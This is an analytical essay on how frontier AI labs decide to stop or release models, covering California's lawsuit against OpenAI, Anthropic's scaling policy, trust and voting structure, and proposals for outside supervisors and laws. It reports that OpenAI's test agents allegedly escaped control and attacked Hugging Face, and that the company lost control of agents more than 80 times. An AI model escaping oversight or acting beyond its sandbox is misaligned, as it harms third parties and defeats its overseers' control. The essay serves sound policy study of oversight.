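California also wants internal records. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the state, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

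OpenAI had already given its own account of the incident in August and September, saying that it had always monitored its highest-risk work closely and had since extended the monitoring. After testing its safeguards again, it also said it believed that those on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This supports OpenAI's claim that its customers were safe, but it doesn't answer California's main allegation, that the company deliberately leaves out or removes those safeguards when it trains and tests experimental models. If the safeguards would have worked, a court may want to know why OpenAI had nothing equally effective in place during the test.

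The complaint's cover page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement with OpenAI. That agreement lets the state take disputes to the same court. But the power it gives the committee is to stop releases, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Nuisance law suits this case better because it concerns harm to the public, whether or not the company has released anything.

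The dispute also shows that the state learns little from OpenAI's promises to keep it informed. The 2025 agreement entitles the attorney general to quarterly meetings with senior executives and "timely information" about the company's operations. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all its known incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

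California is asking for an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. OpenAI's leadership ended the August pause when it judged its safeguards good enough, but a court would have to agree to lift an injunction. But the judge would need to know what went wrong in the other incidents to write an effective order, and California says OpenAI is withholding that information.

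## Anthropic: the pause commitment, the trust and the founders' votes

OpenAI's safety framework left release decisions to leadership from the start. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a promise to stop under stated conditions. That promise stayed in its policy for nearly two and a half years before the company removed it.

### What the 2023 policy required

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of dangerous capability with the protections each one required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

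Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it didn't yet know what protections such models would need. It had therefore promised to meet requirements it had not written. The company doubted that it could meet the requirements for the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models reached those levels.

The promise did affect what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its staff developed filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

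### How the policy changed

The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards; doubles the interval between full assessments to six months; replaces many specific safeguards with general standards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to have tests for the next level ready in advance |
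| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the unilateral pause; adds Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold, and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
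| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports |

The 2024 version followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one field, staff had not designed the tests to give a warning, as the rules required, while models were still a sixfold scale-up short of the danger level.

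Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had added much risk. It then lengthened the testing interval and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, saying that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Few companies publish their own violations, and a three-day delay is minor, but Anthropic was judging its own breaches and relaxing its own rules.

In May 2025, the same month that the ASL-3 protections took effect, Anthropic narrowed what its security had to withstand to meet the standard. The company argued that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking a model than by stealing it, and that few employees were capable of a theft. That may be right, but it made the change just as it had to comply.

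### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic gave three main reasons for removing the promise in February 2026. First, its tests had become hard to interpret. Models passed the quick biology tests, while slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and were out of date by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to reach the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

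The company also argued that if it paused alone, it could leave AI development to less careful rivals. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. Some of the best evidence of that reliance comes from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. A researcher who chose Anthropic because it had promised to pause can't easily take back the years spent working there. Rivals and legislators had also used the policy as a model. Anthropic thus received much of the benefit of its promise before ever having to pause, as Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts.

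The company can reply that it always called the policy a "living document". But in the 2025 version it also called the policy a public commitment, so a reader could reasonably have expected the tests and safeguards to change while the promise itself stayed.

Defenders answer that openly dropping a rule is better than quietly breaking it. If Anthropic no longer expected to pause, leaving the promise in its policy would have misled everyone who relied on it. The company published its reasons and the new text, which let employees, customers and legislators adjust.

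This is a good defence against the charge of deceit, but Anthropic had more than two options. It could have kept a narrower promise, or let only the board and the trust grant exceptions, as it now does when a case for proceeding depends heavily on rivals' risks. It could also have announced the change in advance. Instead, it announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day the policy took effect, so nobody outside the company had time to object before the old promise lapsed.

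The timing also makes some critics' suspicions understandable. On 10 February Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, but would not in itself have forced a pause. Anthropic was already publishing reports on that risk.

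The higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, carried stricter requirements. Less than nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic decided it had met a similar threshold. Under the 2025 policy, it would probably have had to either show that the required safeguards were ready or stop.

### Who approves a release now

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. But these reports come out every three to six months, so a model can reach customers between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish an analysis of it. Neither the board nor the trust has to approve the release.

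Staff who think Anthropic is violating the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. They can take a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can go to a director. The board receives a summary every quarter and must hear promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a serious safety risk. However, a complaint does not suspend a release while the company investigates.

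Anthropic must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance could see it, but they now get a partly redacted version because Anthropic wanted to guard its most sensitive information better as it grew. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks, but fewer people can now notice if a published conclusion doesn't match the private evidence.

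Outside reviewers see a report after the executives have approved it and within a week of the board and the trust seeing it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. It says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust do theirs, and may later require this order. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic made it.

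### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

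The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a single share, known as Class T, which gives it no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They therefore don't have the conflict of interest that OpenAI's nonprofit has through its stake in the company.

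The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Since April 2026 it can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to appoint the reviewers. The trust receives regular briefings, and the board must consult it before amending the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also comments publicly at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

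Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the share-sale filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The policy does give the trust one direct veto, over Risk Reports that depend heavily on the danger from rivals. To stop an ordinary release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

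### The founders' share

The filing creates five classes of shares. Class A shares are for the public and carry one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N, which normally has no vote. Employees other than the founders will get Class E, which can be voted only on a few specified matters. Class T belongs to the trust.

The remaining class, F, is a single share that will be held by a company Anthropic's seven co-founders own. It will carry 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. New shares can't dilute it, so the public won't be able to outvote the founders however many shares it buys, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

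Dario Amodei can't cast this vote alone. A majority of the founders still at the company must agree, which means four of the seven at first and fewer as founders leave. If they can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. With three founders left, two would be enough, and those two could be Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days.

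The founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4 per cent of the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on the filing, gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make each founder's stake worth about $21 billion. A founder who gave away 80 per cent would still have more than $4 billion, so the pledge reduces the founders' financial interest in a release but still leaves it large.

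### Who could stop a release, force one or change the trust

The chief executive can stop a release at any time. The harder case is one in which he wants to proceed and others don't.

Before the share sale, the board had seven seats. The trust chose four directors, ordinary shareholders chose two (the Amodei siblings), and investors with preferred shares chose one. The trust's four directors could block a release by voting together, four to three. But one of them, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026).

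With six directors, the board could split three to three. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had the casting vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He could therefore have approved a release that every director chosen by the trust opposed. The trustees could have prevented this by filling an empty seat, but they had left it open for more than four months.

The company expected to replace its charter when it sold shares, and the new charter may not include the casting vote. Under the new structure, the trust's directors will have a majority of the board's authorised seats. Those seats include empty ones, so a vacancy could still leave the trust's directors without a majority of those voting.

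The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both their seats, but the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no power to block a release. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, sits on its nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent of management, but they exempt companies that a single holder controls.

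It would be difficult to force the founders to release a model they wanted to withhold. A majority of directors could order the release, or replace a chief executive who refused, but the trust chooses most of those directors and can remove them. Public shareholders have too few votes to force a release. The founders' voting share therefore protects a cautious decision from investors, as long as the founders want to be cautious.

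Investors and suppliers can still apply financial pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. The company doesn't have to pay it all at once, and it made money in the first half of 2026. But it can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which would be hard to sustain for long without new models.

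It is less clear who could change the trust. Under the charter that loops examined, nobody could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, so any way to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz concludes from the later filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them.

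If that is right, the employees provide an important check, because the founders can't remove the trust's power on their own. But employees work for the founders and mostly stand to gain from a higher share price. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him. Anthropic's staff might do the same if the trust blocked a valuable release and the founders asked for their support.

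Under the filing, once the founders' share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. An investor who wanted a more compliant board would then normally need two annual elections to replace most of it. Even if someone with no interest in Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

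### The research threshold in November 2026

Three weeks before announcing its pause, Anthropic decided that it had met the most demanding threshold in its policy, the one for automated AI research. A company can meet this threshold if it observes AI helping to double the pace of progress, or expects it to, even if it has no model that replaces its researchers.

The August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed that part of the report with access to the private version, thought the public text understated the acceleration. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the company's example, where growth is ninefold a year, that factor would raise growth to about 76-fold, below the threshold of 81-fold.

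The difference is well within the uncertainty of such estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

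METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. The review could correct the public record, but it came too late to affect any decision Anthropic made over the summer. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, but METR was allowed to disclose that information had been removed, and it described every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

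Anthropic's view then changed within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the share-sale filing. On 2 November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said in a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not seem to have met the threshold. On 10 November it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

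These statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expected, and METR says redactions kept it from sharing some information, including forecasts for future models.

A company that relies on a forecast can act sooner than one that waits for test scores, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the scores show it. Anthropic could have delayed its decision by insisting on firmer data, but it chose not to. That choice gives some support to the argument that leaders are more candid about danger when admitting it doesn't force them to stop.

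Meeting the threshold required little that could slow the company down. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this point:

- pursue ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess systematically whether Claude has developed dangerous goals, partly by examining its internal workings
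- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, subject to outside review

Many of these also appear in its published safety roadmap, which the company describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". The company had started the security projects by April.

The policy then sets out a much stricter list, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry. A developer would have to make a strong case that not even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", could do with less guarded internal tools. Anthropic won't commit to following this list unilaterally. Some of its promises to delay depend on rivals' conduct, and those would not apply in a close race with a careless competitor.

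Even the duty to bring in an outside reviewer for heavily redacted reports may not apply, because it covers only models that have crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of what it expects from future models, it could argue that no existing model qualifies. The trust could still demand a review.

Anthropic's policy didn't require it to announce the decision immediately, only to discuss in its next Risk Report which thresholds it has crossed. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared first in the documents Anthropic uses to sell shares because investors can sue over misleading omissions in them. If so, securities law led the company to disclose the decision earlier than its safety policy required.

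### The steps of 30 November

Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did. In the essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation, Amodei announced three steps:

- The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue.
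- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition had been met.

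The six-week training delay seems to have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and then use them in the postponed run.

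The 14-day wait has a similar limit. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20 per cent faster. If they keep using the old model for two more weeks, they lose 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 days of progress. The wait would matter more if each new model sped up research by much more than the last, which is the situation the research threshold is meant to detect.

But the number of days gained is a poor measure of whether the steps make people safer. A company could use six weeks to fix a security weakness before it has a more dangerous model that someone could steal, and two weeks of testing could reveal a fault before the model helps build its successor. Those benefits depend on what Anthropic does with the time, which the forecast did not measure.

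The pause on general release has no end date and could cost Anthropic more if it lasts. At the start it cost fairly little, because Anthropic had launched new models on 9 November and could keep selling them. Because the pause applies to general release, it also appears to let the company offer a new model to selected customers.

Any market reaction to the announcement is difficult to identify because AI shares were already falling. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 5.5 per cent on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed that fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible limits on data centres. Shares dropped again on 4 December, four days after the essay, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Investors who disliked the pause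 may have contributed to the December drop, but there were many other reasons to sell.

No published rule compelled any of the three steps:

| Step | Nearest rule in the policy | What leadership decided |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Promises to delay that depend on rivals' conduct | To delay without claiming that those conditions applied |
| Pause on general release | A pledge to keep filters against weapons requests at least as robust as the first ones | To stop until the filters improved |
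| 14-day wait | None | To try it as an experiment |

Of the steps, the release pause comes closest to being required by the policy. Releasing a new model with weaker filters than the company's first ones would have broken the pledge. But Amodei described all the steps as "voluntary and unilateral", and the policy does not specify a pause as the remedy for weak filters.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalise the steps over time, but the policy still in force on 2 December contained none of them. Leadership could therefore shorten the 14-day wait or resume general releases without asking the board to amend the policy.

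## Giving the power to stop to an outsider

OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders could end their 2026 pauses whenever they chose. The directors and trustees who might have objected all held their positions under the companies' own governing documents. An outsider could hold the power to stop a lab instead. Proposals range from a visitor who can only inspect the lab and publish findings to a government whose approval is required for each model.

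| Arrangement | What the outsider can do | How the lab could still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Inspect the lab and publish findings | Ignore the findings or end the access |
| Supervisor under contract | Halt certain listed activities | Withdraw from the contract |
| Law enforcing the lab's own policy | Seek a fine if the lab breaks the policy | Weaken the policy |
| Law against releases above a risk level | Punish the release, or order the lab to withdraw the model | Judge the risk acceptable and release before anyone objects |
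| Government approval | Withhold permission | Win approval or an appeal |

The order is approximate. A supervisor with a contract could stop a release that a law of the third kind could not, but a lab can get out of a contract much more easily than a law.

### Evaluators who can look and publish

Amodei (September 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Anthropic immediately committed to one step: giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models.

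Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access during development matters. Evaluators used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Tests of a finished model also can't show whether the lab's monitors cover all its internal work, or how its staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI's experience supports the argument.

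The White House also endorsed outside checks. On 29 September six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

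Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

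METR's first major publication after this announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out under looser terms, which gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore could not check much of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

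Publication can still influence a lab. Less than a week after METR suggested that Anthropic might have met the threshold for automated research, the company told investors that it had. It may have been about to say so anyway. If Anthropic had disagreed, METR could only have published its objection.

### A supervisor who can stop work under contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote *Who Can Say No?* in October 2026, partly in response to the plan for embedded evaluators. The paper defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use that capacity. On this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control. METR's team at Anthropic may detect problems and challenge decisions,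 but it can't interrupt anything.

The definition covers institutional control, which means that somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that a system should stop. Carrying out that decision also requires technical control, the ability to stop the system. A supervisor's order would do little good if the lab's staff could not find all the copies of a model that was spreading across their computers.

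Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisory team inside each lab. It would have the access that evaluators already get, plus two things they lack:

- **Separate funding.** All the participating labs would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the supervisors from it.
- **A power to stop.** The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions. The proposed list is starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

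A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the stop power would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them. The lab would also publish a list of who held each power and who could override it.

An outside supervisor's refusal would be binding, and it could cover more than release. The supervisor could hold back a training run, or keep agents in their sandbox, even if the lab never planned to sell the model. That matters because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test. But to stop them, the supervisor would have needed to recognize warning signs that OpenAI's own staff saw in May and June but did not understand.

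The main weakness is that a contract binds only a lab that signs it and stays in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a lab told to stop years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. This would give the lab a reason to stay, but they admit it would not stop an unwilling lab from leaving, and they expect lasting supervision to need a law. In the meantime, a long notice period would help. If a lab had to give a year's notice before leaving, the supervisor could still stop any model that was close to release when the dispute began.

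The outsider's power to stop a release would take effect only once a set number of labs had signed, so that no lab would be the only one under supervision. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for steps that one lab can take alone, such as naming the person responsible for each major decision and publishing the map of powers. None of these steps would stop a release, but a lab that published the map would have to disclose that no outsider could stop one.

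A stop power also needs detailed rules, which the authors leave for later, on how much evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how the lab can appeal. They suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and they want supervisors to also record their decisions not to act. They concede that supervisors will depend on the lab for access and for help understanding what they see. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might benefit if labs adopted the idea.

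### Comparing the time to build with the time to check

A supervisor with the power to stop a lab is of little use if each review finishes after the next model is ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each lab to publish two numbers for every new generation of models. One is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were set in advance.

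Suppose a lab finishes a new model every three months and an outside team takes four months to review each one. After a year, the lab has built four models and the team has checked two. After two years, the lab has built eight and the team has checked five. The team falls further behind, and the lab keeps building on models that the team hasn't finished checking. The paper calls this backlog "review debt".

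METR's review of Anthropic's July models is an example of the problem, since it came out only four days before Anthropic released new ones.

The two numbers don't define a danger level by themselves, because a good review can be short or take longer than training. So each lab would also state in advance which checks had to be complete before it took the next major step. The supervisor would keep the records, because a lab could otherwise start the first clock late or declare a review finished early. Rosenbacke and colleagues still expect people to game both numbers as soon as they matter, and acknowledge that a review finished on time can be wrong.

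### Laws that hold labs to their own policies

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union has a broader law that covers such models. The table lists the parts most relevant to release decisions.

| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
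| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general; a new state office oversees the reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; report incidents; keep the model secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No approval needed, but the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

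SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send that office summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The act protects employees who report serious dangers.

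The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but a company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for having a lax one, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI reported revenue of $6.7 billion for its latest quarter, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. A court order to change its behaviour would matter much more, and California is seeking one under older laws in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

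SB 53 may still lead a lab to act more carefully. Executives have a reason to get the facts right if they know that a false statement about catastrophic risk could bring a state investigation. Legislators can also use incident reports as evidence for a stronger law.

### Laws that forbid a dangerous release

New York nearly adopted a rule of this kind. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Companies could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

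Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments passed in 2026. They removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs' disclosures. The final act therefore holds labs to their own policies, as SB 53 does.

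Even under the original ban, the lab's leaders would have first decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that they were wrong. The prospect of that challenge would have given the lab's lawyers a strong reason to study the safety team's objections. But customers could have been using the model for months before a judge ruled, unless the state learned of the danger in time to seek a court order.

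The EU's rules come closer to a ban on releases above a risk level. Under the AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause serious harm on a large scale. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the code promise to set an acceptable level of risk in advance, and to develop, release or use a model only if its risks stay within that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

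The company decides how much risk is acceptable and whether its model stays within that limit, so leaders keep much of their discretion. But around the time a signatory releases a model, it has to explain its decisions in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies and require them to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

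The European Commission's powers extend further than California's or New York's, and its possible fines are much larger. A fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $800 million for OpenAI, based on its latest quarterly revenue. But the Commission is most likely to use its strongest measures after a release, and a recall can't retrieve published weights. A company could also withdraw its model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

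All three laws use computing power to help identify the models they cover. Computing power is easy to measure, but labs keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. A threshold that covered every frontier model when legislators chose it may miss some a few years later, unless a regulator can update it.

### Government approval before release

No American law requires a lab to get the government's permission before it releases a frontier model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing an advanced model. A developer that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The model would not have to pass the tests. The bill would also have the department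 propose a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing.

Anthropic favoured a weaker government power to block models in October 2026. On the 16th, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than legislation already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

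If the government had to prove imminent danger before stopping a release, it would find it hard to act in time. A model that could help someone start an epidemic might be on sale for a year before anyone tried to use it that way, so the catastrophe would not be imminent on the day of release. The lab would also hold most of the evidence the government needed to prove its case.

Amodei supported a stronger power six weeks later, in the November essay that also announced Anthropic's pause. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants any AI legislation to do:

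- require a risk assessment whenever a lab begins to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- make frontier models undergo testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license, for risks from biology, hacking, loss of control and other threats to national security
- require every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators
- set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement
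- moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry

Under the testing principle, the government could block a model's release, or its internal training and use, if these posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Including internal training and use closes the main gap in a rule that covers only release. Unacceptable risk is also a much lower standard than the draft bill's standard of imminent catastrophe, and Amodei describes "a well-defined administrative process" rather than a court case.

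The outline leaves open whether a lab would need the government's approval before releasing a model or could go ahead unless the government objected, so it is unclear whether a slow agency would hold up a release or let it through. Legislators would also have to define an unacceptable risk. The speed limit is closer to an enforceable rule, because Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model is allowed to help improve future ones. A regulator could check whether the lab had waited, but would still have to judge which models were capable enough to count.

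Anthropic might gain from such a law, which would force rivals to bear costs that Anthropic has already accepted. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that suit itself. Testing and reporting also have fixed costs that a large lab can absorb more easily than a small one. But the law would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which makes it an unlikely way to protect the company's business. The principles also answer the complaint that careful labs can't bind their rivals. As Amodei puts it, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

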